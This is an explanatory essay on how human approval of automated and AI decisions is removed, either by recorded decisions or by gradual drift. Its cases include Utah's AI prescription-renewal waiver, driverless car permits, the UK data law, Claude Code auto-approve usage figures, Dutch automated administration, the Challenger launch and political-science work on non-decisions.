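If recorded decisions are easier to find than slow changes in practice, historians could greatly overestimate how many handovers to machines involved a recorded decision. Suppose that 20 of 100 handovers happened by recorded decision and 80 by slow change. If historians find 90% of the recorded decisions and 5% of the slow changes, they will have 18 cases of the first and 4 of the second. They would conclude that 82% of handovers involve a recorded decision, when the true figure is 20%. Nobody knows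 the real percentages, and the error is smaller if slow changes are easier to find than this example assumes.

Complete replacement is unusual. TIME's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away* describes the work of the economist James Bessen, who looked at 271 occupations from the 1950 US census. He could attribute the disappearance of only one by 2010, the lift operator, largely to automation. Automation usually takes over some of a job's tasks and leaves the person in place with less to do and perhaps less say, so there is rarely a last day to write about.

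The table scores the clearest single step in each case, with the outcome set at the level of the whole city, industry or scheme.

| Step | Datable | Foreseeable | Informative | Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A New York owner converts a building's lifts | Yes | Yes, though not which building or when | Slightly | No, except for that building |
| The FAA drops the weight rule, April 1965 | Yes | Yes, after the 1947 hearings | Yes | Perhaps for some years |
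| The New York Stock Exchange starts its Hybrid Market, 2006–07 | Yes, for each stock | Yes, from the published rules | Yes | Probably not for US share trading |
| A Cabinet committee approves Robodebt, 25 March 2015 | Yes | Yes, by officials who knew of the proposal | Yes | Probably |

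## Where is human approval of AI actions being removed now?

In October 2025, Utah officials allowed Doctronic, a health technology company, to renew prescriptions with AI. This is close to the hypothetical case of the hospital committee that voted to drop a doctor's signature. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft" in the title, the office's director and the company's chief executive signed it on 23 October, and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed the next day.

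### Utah's prescription waiver

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The software checks a national database for a newer prescription and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It then either renews the medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and the agreement excludes controlled substances. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), it can renew 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, including the blood thinner apixaban.

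Utah allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. The agreement leaves that rule in place, but the licensing division promises not to enforce it against Doctronic for these renewals. It makes a similar promise to any clinician working for the company whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. Every renewal therefore still carries a licensed doctor's name, even if no doctor has looked at it, so an investigator who checked only the names would not notice the change.

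Under the agreement, doctors step back in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Review every renewal afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | Review 5–10% of renewals each month |

Human sign-off ends after phase one. In phase two, a doctor can still find a mistake, but the patient may already be taking the tablets. In phase three, doctors will not see most renewals. If the software makes the same error for 20 patients in one month, a random 5% sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one of those patients, and a 10% sample has about an 88% chance. An error that affects only one patient has at most a 10% chance of being in the sample.

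This case has at least three possible handover dates. Officials signed in October, the program went live in December according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and doctors' sign-off on renewals ends when phase two begins. The signing changed who could lawfully authorise a renewal, but ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that in July 2026, more than eight months later, doctors were still reviewing every order and the company expected to move to full automation soon. Both the signing and the start of phase two are decision events, and a risk model that recorded only the signing would date the end of doctors' review too early.

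The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the condition for starting phase two. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the whole pilot used to advance after filling 250 prescriptions, but now each group of medicines advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office still has to approve the move. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, the pilot now moves to phase two in nine steps instead of one.

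The change is sensible. Under the old condition, 250 renewals, mostly of blood-pressure tablets, could have ended the sign-off for blood thinners too. But 250 is still a small number for finding rare mistakes. If the software made a serious error in 1.2% of renewals, there would be about a one in twenty chance that doctors saw no serious errors in 250 renewals.

Anyone who read the agreement in October 2025 could have foreseen the end of the sign-off, but would have got some of the details wrong. The grouping has changed, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a plan to sample 10% of cases in the second phase, whereas the signed agreement has doctors reviewing all of them.

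### Who could have stopped it

The AI office can't grant a waiver alone, so either of the two state agencies could have blocked this one by refusing to sign. The state's medical licensing board had no such power. Its head, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues learned of the program from the news.

In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, because patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied the next day that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal in phase one. This was true, but the board's objection applies mostly to later phases. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the office and sees new proposals, so the board now has some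 influence but still no veto.

Early results give the office reasons to continue. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reported that reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. About three months after the launch, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had little firm evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. These results all come from the phase in which a doctor could correct the software before the pharmacy filled a prescription.

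Utah's waiver also expires, which helps the case of gradual disempowerment's critics. The agreement covered 12 months, to October 2026, and the office says that any continuation requires a decision and is not automatic. This is unusual, because in most organisations a machine keeps its authority until somebody takes it away. Either side can also end the agreement at any time. The time limit is somewhat flexible, since the agreement allowed a single extension of up to 12 months and the office now says it may grant two.

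Meanwhile the office has approved more waivers. One lets a company called Legion Health renew psychiatric medicines, but not drugs such as antipsychotics (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*). In October, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

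The most significant of these is for Nolla Health, whose software can issue a patient's first prescription for an acne cream. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions daily after the fact for the next 500, and then check a weekly sample. The office describes different rules, under which two independent doctors must approve each prescription at first, and doctors and the AI must agree at least 95% of the time before the company can apply to move to the next stage.

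Doctronic's agreement had ruled out new prescriptions, and within a year the same office allowed another company's software to write them. This looks like the invented benefits agency, where each removal of human approval made the next one easier. But the steps don't simply get riskier, since software is probably safer prescribing an acne cream for a healthy adult than renewing a blood thinner for another 90 days. The Nolla pilot also provides for restoring human approval, because a severe adverse event pauses the software's authority and returns every prescription to a doctor.

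Either agency could have stopped Doctronic's AI from renewing prescriptions in Utah by refusing to sign. A refusal would have had much less effect on American medicine as a whole, because Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Federal regulators could still intervene, because a state can waive only its own rules.

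### Permits for cars without drivers

Regulators often handle driverless cars similarly, one company and one area at a time. In August 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration exempted Amazon's Zoox from some vehicle standards so that it could demonstrate robotaxis with no steering wheel or pedals on public roads. That month, New York City gave Waymo its first permit to test autonomous cars there. The permit covered up to eight cars, each with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

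Both permits have a date and a named regulator, but the Zoox exemption would be harder to undo in one respect, because the cars have no controls. A regulator can order Waymo to keep its specialists. It can also take Zoox's cars off the road, but it can't put a driver in them. Similarly, airlines could not easily return a flight engineer to a cockpit that Boeing had built for two.

When Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat to watch the car. In January 2026 Tesla began to offer some rides without one. Somebody at Tesla made that decision on a particular day, but no regulator had to approve it because Texas did not yet require a permit. A state law passed in 2025 now requires authorisation for commercial vehicles that run without a driver. The permit requirement also created a public record of steps that companies could previously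 take in private.

### One law and many handovers

A change in general law can remove the need for human approval at thousands of organisations at once. Under the UK's previous data protection rules, an organisation could let software alone make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on someone only if the decision was necessary for a contract, a law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented.

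The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed this. It became law on 19 June 2025, and its new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now let software decide alone in most cases, as long as they tell people about it, let them contest the result and give them a human review if they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

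Suppose a letting agency wants software to reject unsuitable tenants. Before the Act, the agency had to qualify for an exception or have a person genuinely take part in each decision. Now a person can review the decision afterwards, and only for applicants who object. If one rejected applicant in 20 asks for a review, nobody at the agency will review the other 19 rejections.

The Act has a definite date, and it was foreseeable because an earlier government had put a similar bill before Parliament, which fell when the 2024 election was called. But the Act did not itself remove any human approvers, because each organisation still has to decide whether to use the new freedom. No public register lists those that do. An event tree could include the Act as one branch, but the modeller would then have to estimate how many organisations use that freedom, how quickly, and for which decisions.

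The Act also lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement in a decision. A decision without such involvement counts as solely automated, so a future minister could reclassify many decisions without any organisation changing what its staff do.

### Laws that put a person back

Some US states have instead passed laws to keep humans responsible for denying health insurance coverage. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, a health insurer can refuse, delay or reduce care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional makes the decision. Insurers may still use AI in the process. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review such denials individually, and Texas barred the firms that review treatment requests from using automated systems to make adverse decisions.

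These laws are good evidence that people can restore human sign-off by a recorded decision, and that they can do it for a whole market at once, so that no insurer is at a disadvantage for keeping its doctors. However, California's requirement applies only to denials, so an insurer can still let software approve treatment by itself. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect patients from wrongful refusals. If the concern is whether people keep the ability to run the system, approvals matter too, because an insurer that automates approvals will need fewer people who know how to judge a claim. The law also can't guarantee that a doctor who signs a denial has read the file.

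A restriction on AI doesn't always restore human approval of its actions. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that since January 2026, Oregon has prohibited a "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title. This stops a company from calling its software a nurse, but whether the software may do some of a nurse's work is a separate question. Counting the law as a return of human authority would therefore overstate its effect.

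### Promises about weapons

Governments have also made promises about human control of weapons, but these are harder for outsiders to check. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their published accounts of the meeting. The commitment covers that one decision but leaves out almost everything else a military might hand to AI, such as choosing targets for drones or recommending when to strike.

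The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons is broader and less strict. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each strike, so a commander could drop an approval step and still comply.

Even a strict promise to keep human approval would be difficult to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors enforced a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. They told the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. AI systems offer no comparable physical measurement, and an army could delete the screen on which an operator confirms a target without changing how its drones look.

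The deletion would still be a decision event, and the army's engineers could probably find it in a log within minutes, but a rival government might never learn of it. For military AI, whether a step can be dated depends a good deal on who is trying to date it.

### Permissions and settings

Ordinary users also give authority to personal agents, which are AI systems that act for one person and can now send email and make purchases from accounts the user connects. Connecting an account is a clear grant of authority, because the user clicks to allow it and the email provider or shop can record when. The user may still have to approve individual actions afterwards. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, for example, it said the agent would ask for permission before actions with real consequences, such as a purchase. A user who later lets an agent spend up to £50 without asking gives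 up that approval for every purchase within the limit, including ones she hasn't thought of yet.

The best public figures on this kind of choice come from software development. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default it asks before most such actions, but users can turn on full auto-approve, which lets it take them all without asking. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic researchers used tools meant to protect users' privacy to analyse large numbers of sessions, and compared users with different amounts of experience.

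Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, they used it in over 40%. The increase was gradual, with no point at which users suddenly began to trust the agent.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is the work the agent does between a person's instruction and the next time it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. If so, people have lost less control than the drop in approvals suggests, at least while they are still watching.

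People supervising an agent have more to watch as it works for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic also estimated that, among individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible. These estimates relied on Claude's reading of the records, which don't always show whether a person is checking the agent's work. They also describe the agents of early 2026, and agents have become much more capable since.

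The rise from 20% to 40% doesn't prove that individual people grew more trusting. People who dislike approving every step may use the tool more, or people who find it worrying may stop using it. Suppose that 20% of beginners always use full auto-approve, the rest never do, and nobody ever changes. If the first group is about 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, 40% of experienced users will still use full auto-approve. Some of the increase is probably real learning, but the comparison alone can't show how much.

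The critics are right that each use of full auto-approve fits the definition of a decision event. A particular person gives the agent authority to run commands without asking, and a computer can record when she does it to the second. But the choice is easy to reverse, and the same programmer may approve every step herself one day and use full auto-approve the next. Among a million sessions, changing the setting in one moves the share that use full auto-approve by 0.0001 percentage points.

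A modeller could list Utah's signatures and the UK's Act and give each a probability. Doing this for millions of settings would not be useful, but she could predict fairly well that the share would rise as people gained experience. She can learn something about where human approval is going from the share, but not from any single choice within it. She also depends on Anthropic for the figure. Utah's agreements are public documents, but only the programmer, perhaps an employer, and the company that runs the agent can see a programmer's settings. That company decides whether to count them and whether to publish the result.

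## Can institutions hand over authority without deciding to?

Every programmer who turns on full auto-approve changes a setting, even if few other people can see it. In a large institution, though, people can lose authority over a function while the rule that gives it to them stays the same. Political scientists were studying this kind of change long before AI agents existed. In the introduction to a book on rich democracies, Streeck and Thelen (2005) complained that scholars tended to understate how much institutions were changing or to treat every change as a minor adjustment. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen (2010) attributed this to theories in which institutions stay much the same until an outside shock breaks them.

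Mahoney and Thelen open with the British House of Lords. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish this chamber of hereditary aristocrats but never did. Instead, a Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative one added members appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour one later removed most of the hereditary members. By 2006 the chamber had become a notable defender of civil liberties. Each reform was a dated Act of Parliament, so the case supports the view that gradual change consists of decisions, but other institutions have changed just as much and left far less of a record.

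### Four modes of gradual change

Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four modes by asking what happens to the old rules and whether anyone introduces new ones.

- In *displacement*, new rules replace old ones, either quickly or slowly. In China and Cuba, market institutions compete with state control and may slowly overtake it as more people defect to them. In the Netherlands, a reform of 1990 moved traffic offences out of criminal law, and computers began to issue fines that police officers, prosecutors and judges used to decide.
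- In *layering*, people place new rules beside old ones, which stay in force. European conservatives could not dismantle public pensions, so they added voluntary private ones alongside. Utah's waiver for Doctronic likewise left the state's rule on who may prescribe in force.
- In *drift*, as with the British royal veto, a rule stays the same but circumstances change its effect. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party neglected to move parliamentary seats to the cities as people moved there, which helped it stay in power. Dutch officials remained formally responsible for awarding student grants while computers took over the assessment.
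- In *conversion*, people turn an existing rule or institution to a new purpose. The YMCA began with a mainly religious mission, and new leaders gradually made it a broader community organisation. The Dutch tax office works out each citizen's income in order to tax it, and other agencies now use the same figure to run means-tested benefits.

### How Dutch officials lost their say over student grants

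The student grants are the best documented of these handovers. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) used them to show how discretion, the freedom to judge what a rule means in a particular case, moved from the officials who dealt with the public to the people who designed the software.

The early officials had wide discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were getting on. They gave one girl less than a boy would have received because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford to pay for an education.

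| Period | What officials did | What computers did |
|---|---|---|
| Until the mid-1960s | Judged each student's ability and need | Nothing |
| From the mid-1960s | Judged applications, in increasingly standard ways | Stored records and printed decisions |
| By the early 1980s | Accepted or rejected the computer's proposal | Proposed each decision |
| From 1986 | Typed in forms, while a few handled objections | Made each decision |
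| From about 1996 | Maintained the systems and helped students use them | Took data directly from students and other agencies, and made each decision |

Bovens and Zouridis explain why automation spread from one task to the next. A computer that prints decision letters needs a template, and a template needs a fixed set of possible outcomes. Once the outcomes are fixed, officials can reach them by a standard method. That method requires the same information about every student, so the agency can also standardise the form students fill in. Automating the last step therefore created pressure to standardise all the earlier ones, even though the manager who ordered the first computer may have wanted only legible letters.

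By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for every application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. The Student Finance Act of 1986 then set out the assessment in great detail, and an independent agency replaced the ministry's grants directorate. The agency's staff entered forms into the computer, which decided the applications without them. A person looked at an application only if the student objected.

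The 1986 reform is easy to date, and it meets the definition of a decision event because it ended the officials' power to reject a proposal. But Bovens and Zouridis call it the formal confirmation of a change that had already happened, and anyone who had watched the officials press their buttons in 1985 would have learned little from it. If Parliament had rejected the Act, the officials would probably have gone on pressing their buttons. The reform did make the process harder to reverse. An official with a reject button can start using it again, but after 1986 the agency had hardly any such officials left.

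Traffic fines, by contrast, changed all at once. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if, say, a road sign had been missing. Police and prosecutors had kept their records on computers since the late 1970s, but they still judged the cases themselves. The 1990 reform introduced fixed fines and a central collection agency, and Bovens and Zouridis write that the old system disappeared "in a single stroke". A camera now photographed the number plate, and no prosecutor considered the circumstances unless the driver appealed.

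The two handovers happened in the same country within a few years of each other and used similar technology, but only the handover of traffic fines has a clear date. The law probably explains much of the difference. Criminal law entitled a driver to an individual judgment, so the government had to change the law before a computer could take over. The ministry regarded student grants as more of a favour than a right, so it was free to standardise them gradually.

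Politicians and administrators approved the new regulations and paid for the computers, but Bovens and Zouridis found that they never explicitly debated whether the overall change was desirable. Critics of the idea of gradual disempowerment can therefore show that someone approved many of the steps, though those people were mostly deciding on budgets and procedures.

### Where the discretion went

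Software designers now had to decide what vague legal terms meant. An administrative court later rejected the way they had coded the grants system's rules on travel expenses. A designer who misreads a rule affects every student in the country, not just the students whose files one official handles.

The change also had benefits. Decisions no longer depended on who could sew or who owned a car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system supported the whole decision. The research also found that staff made most of their mistakes when the system supported only part of a decision, because they relied on it too heavily. If this holds more widely, a human sign-off may protect people least when software does most of the work and a person must do the rest.

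Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that computers made 77% of Dutch decisions on child benefit applications in 2014. Computers also decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year, which left roughly 1.1 million for officials. The software selects which returns officials handle, using rules about the risk of fraud.

Formal authority has hardly moved. A minister or senior manager still has to approve each new application and each new link between agencies. But people had added to the tax and child benefit systems over many years, and by the time of the study even IT experts could not separate the rules for deciding cases from the rest of the software. Someone reading a complete file of approvals could see who had authorised each addition but still might not learn how the system decides a case.

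Other researchers doubt that officials lost as much discretion as this account suggests. Zouridis and colleagues report a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff in automated agencies still had room for interpretation, but that the computers had hidden it. Staff can, for instance, adjust what they enter until the system produces the result they want. Formal records can therefore overstate discretion, as the job descriptions of the grants officials did in the early 1980s, or understate it, as they may for a clerk who supposedly only types in forms.

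### What decisions remain in each mode

Displacement and layering both leave a new rule with a date, but finding that rule may explain little of the loss. One of Mahoney and Thelen's examples of layering is a voucher scheme that lets parents spend public money at other schools. The legislature changes nothing about the neighbourhood schools, but they lose pupils and funding as parents use their vouchers. The damage depends on thousands of later choices by parents who were only picking a school.

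Conversion can also usually be traced to an act on a particular date, because somebody has to connect the tax database to the benefits system. That person may see the link as a way to save citizens from filling in a form twice. But it also gives a calculation authority over something it wasn't made for, much as Robodebt used annual tax records to assess fortnightly benefits. Such links can be hard to undo. Zouridis and colleagues found that when an agency withdrew a decision it had stored as a code, staff could not always delete the code and sometimes could only add a note that it was wrong.

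Drift leaves the least trace of a decision. An agency's rules might require staff to review 100 automated decisions a week. Staff would review 10% of decisions when the software makes 1,000 a week, but only 0.5% once it makes 20,000. The agency would have complied with its rule every week, and nobody would have decided to reduce human review. To restore the original share, somebody would have to propose 2,000 reviews a week and find the staff to do them, while an opponent would only have to block the proposal.

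The political scientist Jacob Hacker thinks such opponents are often the main cause of drift. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), he criticised scholars who saw that most American social programmes had survived the 1980s and 1990s and concluded that little had changed. But the programmes were covering a shrinking share of the risks people faced, partly because conservatives and business groups had blocked attempts to update them.

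One of his examples begins with a minor clause in a 1974 law on employee benefits, which exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. Almost nobody noticed it at the time. Companies then rushed to set up such plans, which let them escape state rules and avoid sharing medical risks with other firms. To keep their advantage, they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily.

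A historian of this case could date the law, each company's switch and some of the failed attempts at revision. The failed attempts matter a great deal to Hacker's argument, but they don't meet the definition of a decision event because they didn't change anyone's authority. Hacker makes a similar complaint about his own field, which treated the defeat of health care reform in the early 1990s as a "nonevent". Critics could widen their definition to cover refusals, and perhaps successful efforts to keep a question off the agenda. They would still miss some cases, since Hacker accepts that drift is sometimes wholly inadvertent. If nobody at the agency ever notices that 100 reviews have become too few, there is no refusal to record.

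### Telling the modes apart

To use these categories, an analyst must be able to recognise them in practice. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, objected that scholars had named drift, conversion and layering without giving clear empirical signs of each, and proposed observable indicators. For a handover to software, an investigator might look for a new rule in force beside an old one (layering), an instruction to use an old rule for a new purpose (conversion), or an unchanged rule with a shrinking effect (drift).

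The student grants show why drift and conversion are hard to tell apart. Between the mid-1960s and the early 1980s, the officials' formal responsibility stayed the same while their actual influence shrank. This looks like drift if the officials just got used to accepting the computer's proposals, but more like conversion if their managers deliberately redefined "assessing an application" as "checking the computer's proposal". A historian has to know what the managers intended to decide which it was, and an office is much more likely to keep its regulations than a record of anyone's intentions.

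The theorists also disagree about when to expect each mode. For example, an agency might have loosely worded rules in a country where many groups can block a new law. Hacker expects conversion in that case, because reformers who can't change the law will use the freedom it already gives them. Mahoney and Thelen adapted their scheme from a later version of Hacker's, but they expect drift in the same agency, because they think groups that can block a new law can usually also block a new use of the old one.

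This disagreement affects what a risk modeller can look for. If Hacker is right about the agency, the modeller can expect to find a memo or a new instruction when authority moves and can list it as an event, but if Mahoney and Thelen are right, there may be no act to find. Hacker advises looking at what a policy does for people as well as at its rules, although he admits that good data on this are scarce. The Dutch figures of 77% and 90% are roughly this kind of data. They show how much software decides, but a figure for a single year can't show how the share reached that level.

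### The Challenger launches

NASA examined its problem repeatedly and in writing, unlike the agency that never noticed its falling share of reviews. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the programme's records and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996.

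Engineers first found O-ring damage from hot gas on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. The design did not allow for any such damage, but they studied it, concluded that the joint still had a safe margin, and classed the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with damaged rings, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted and usually reached the same conclusion. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from the design as normal because nothing terrible has followed.

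NASA held a formal readiness review by engineers and managers at several levels before every flight. In 1985, after gas burned through one O-ring and damaged its backup during a flight, the agency imposed a formal constraint on further launches. The manager responsible for the boosters then waived it for each flight that followed, up to and including Challenger's last.

Suppose that reviewers will accept damage up to 15% worse than the worst they have accepted so far. After ten increases of 15%, they accept about four times the original damage (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4). Each record shows a 15% increase, and the reviewers never consider a fourfold increase at any meeting. The real damage did not grow this steadily, but Vaughan found the same basic pattern, in which people made recorded decisions about single flights and nobody decided how much risk the whole programme should accept.

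Critics can point out that the story ends with a clear decision. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying because the forecast temperature was far lower than at any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. If they had stood by it, NASA would almost certainly have postponed the launch, and the crew would probably have survived that week. The managers' decision to withdraw the advice passes all four tests for the loss of Challenger.

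It is a much weaker explanation of why NASA was flying with a joint that it knew did not work as designed. Vaughan argued that the managers followed the rules and demanded the kind of evidence that earlier reviews had taught them to expect, and that the engineers could not produce enough of it in one evening. She rejected the popular view that the managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. Postponing the launch would have saved this crew, but NASA would still have had the same joint, and the same habit of accepting damage to it, at the next launch in cold weather.

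An organisation that removes human approvals one at a time could easily make the same mistake if it compares each proposal only with the one before. NASA's reviewers could at any point have compared the damage to the rings with the original design, which allowed none. The case is not direct evidence about automation, because NASA did not hand any authority to a machine.

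## Are defaults and omissions decisions?

NASA's managers reviewed every shuttle flight, but nobody asked them to decide how much O-ring damage the programme should tolerate overall. Political scientists would call the result a non-decision, an outcome that stands because someone kept the question off the agenda or because nobody raised it. Critics of gradual disempowerment need to say whether such outcomes count as choices.

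### Questions that nobody asks

The idea comes from a dispute in the 1960s about who really ran American cities. Some researchers had looked at who won when a city made an important decision. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that this method misses grievances that a community's values, rules and power relations keep from ever reaching a decision. They distinguished such cases from deciding not to act, which is what a council does when it debates a complaint and votes to do nothing.

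Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a small town whose school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet. The administrators knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves. Bachrach and Baratz accept that the administrators decided to keep quiet. But the town's leaders had never ruled on the grievances, so a historian looking for their ruling would find none.

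One objection is that nobody can study something that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz replied that an investigator can still observe the grievance and whatever is holding it back. *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, a 1971 article, complained that nobody, including the people who introduced the idea, had yet done empirical research explicitly on non-decisions, and that the necessary data were hard or impossible to get. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that researchers could do the same work by studying ordinary decisions. He also thought the term confused outcomes that someone had secretly arranged with outcomes that came from a community's general bias.

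Debnam's distinction is useful for AI. If a software supplier persuades a hospital's chairman to drop "should a doctor still sign?" from the agenda, somebody has acted, and an investigator may find an email showing it. There would be no such email if the question had never occurred to anyone at the hospital.

Bachrach and Baratz later redefined a non-decision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's interests. Lukes (1974) argued in *Power* that this was a mistake, because a decision is a conscious choice between alternatives. He argued that people who benefit from an arrangement may feel so secure that they never notice an alternative, and that they can keep the arrangement going just by following the usual procedures. Critics of gradual disempowerment face the same objection if they say that managers "decided" to do without a human sign-off they had never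 considered.

### Two steel cities

The political scientist Matthew Crenson studied inaction by comparing it with action in a similar place. His book *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes discusses at length, compares East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago passed an air pollution control law in 1949, but Gary did not act until 1962.

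East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation, while Gary had a strong one and depended on a single company, US Steel, which had built the city. Crenson concluded that US Steel's reputation for power had kept air pollution from being raised as an issue in Gary for years, although the company took almost no public action on it. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and then take no position. He thought an open fight might have achieved something. A public refusal would at least have given the campaigners a decision to oppose.

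Gary and East Chicago differed in both their employers and their parties, so comparing them could not show which difference was responsible. Crenson then tested his explanation using interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution was less likely to become a political issue where industry had a reputation for power.

The larger sample does not settle what the people of Gary wanted. Lukes thinks it safe to assume that they would rather not have been poisoned, as long as they could have clean air without losing their jobs. Baldwin argues in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that this condition is the central issue. A steelworker in a city with one big employer might have weighed the smoke against his wages and chosen to say nothing. His silence would then have been a choice, though a heavily constrained one.

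Some apparent omissions may also result from an unrecorded act. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in “The Region”* (2018) quotes a man named Weigand on the obstacles he met in his work in the same part of Indiana. He said a company could sometimes keep the pollution rules from being enforced just by calling city hall and mentioning that it could move an operation elsewhere. A particular person made each such call on a particular day, but an investigator reading the council's minutes would find no trace of it.

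Crenson's method could work for AI while places still differ in how they handle it. A researcher could compare a country that debated whether doctors should sign AI prescriptions with a similar country that never did. But the method needs a similar place that acted differently, as East Chicago did, and no such place would exist if competition led every country to hand over prescribing at about the same time.

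### What happens if the answer is no

Even when a question reaches the agenda, the people who vote on it may have little control. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies votes in which one side writes the proposal and the other can only accept or reject it. If the voters reject it, a fallback takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The paper shows that if the proposer wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters will accept, the proposer can generally get more spending approved when the fallback is worse for the voters.

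The same reasoning applies to automation. Suppose an agency's board can set the agency's level of automation anywhere from 0, where people do everything, to 100, where software does. The board prefers 40 and dislikes being 10 points too high as much as 10 points too low. The agency's technology department writes the proposal and wants as much automation as possible.

If refusal would leave automation at 10, the board would be 30 points below its ideal, so it will accept anything up to 30 points above, which is 70. If refusal would leave automation at 35, the board will accept only up to 45. For any fallback *f* below 40, the highest level it will accept is

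40 + (40 − f) = 80 − f

| Level if the board refuses | Highest level the department can get |
|---|---|
| 10 | 70 |
| 25 | 55 |
| 35 | 45 |
| 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 |

The board chose freely and with full knowledge each time. The minutes would record an approval whether automation ended up at 70 or 45, and the fallback alone accounts for the 25-point difference. An analyst who recorded only the vote would miss the main reason for the result.

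In the last row, the department has no reason to propose anything. The board would prefer 40, but it can only vote on proposals, and the department will never propose less than 60. Automation therefore stays at 60 without a vote, which is a non-decision even though the board knows what it wants.

Oregon's school budgets offered a test of the model, because school boards needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit. The limit grew by 6% a year from a base that depended on the district's spending in 1916. Under Romer and Rosenthal's simplified formula, a district with a base of $10,000 could raise about $370,000 in 1978 without a vote. In a district with a base near zero, rejecting the budget would have left almost nothing for the schools. The model predicts that such districts would spend more, other things being equal.

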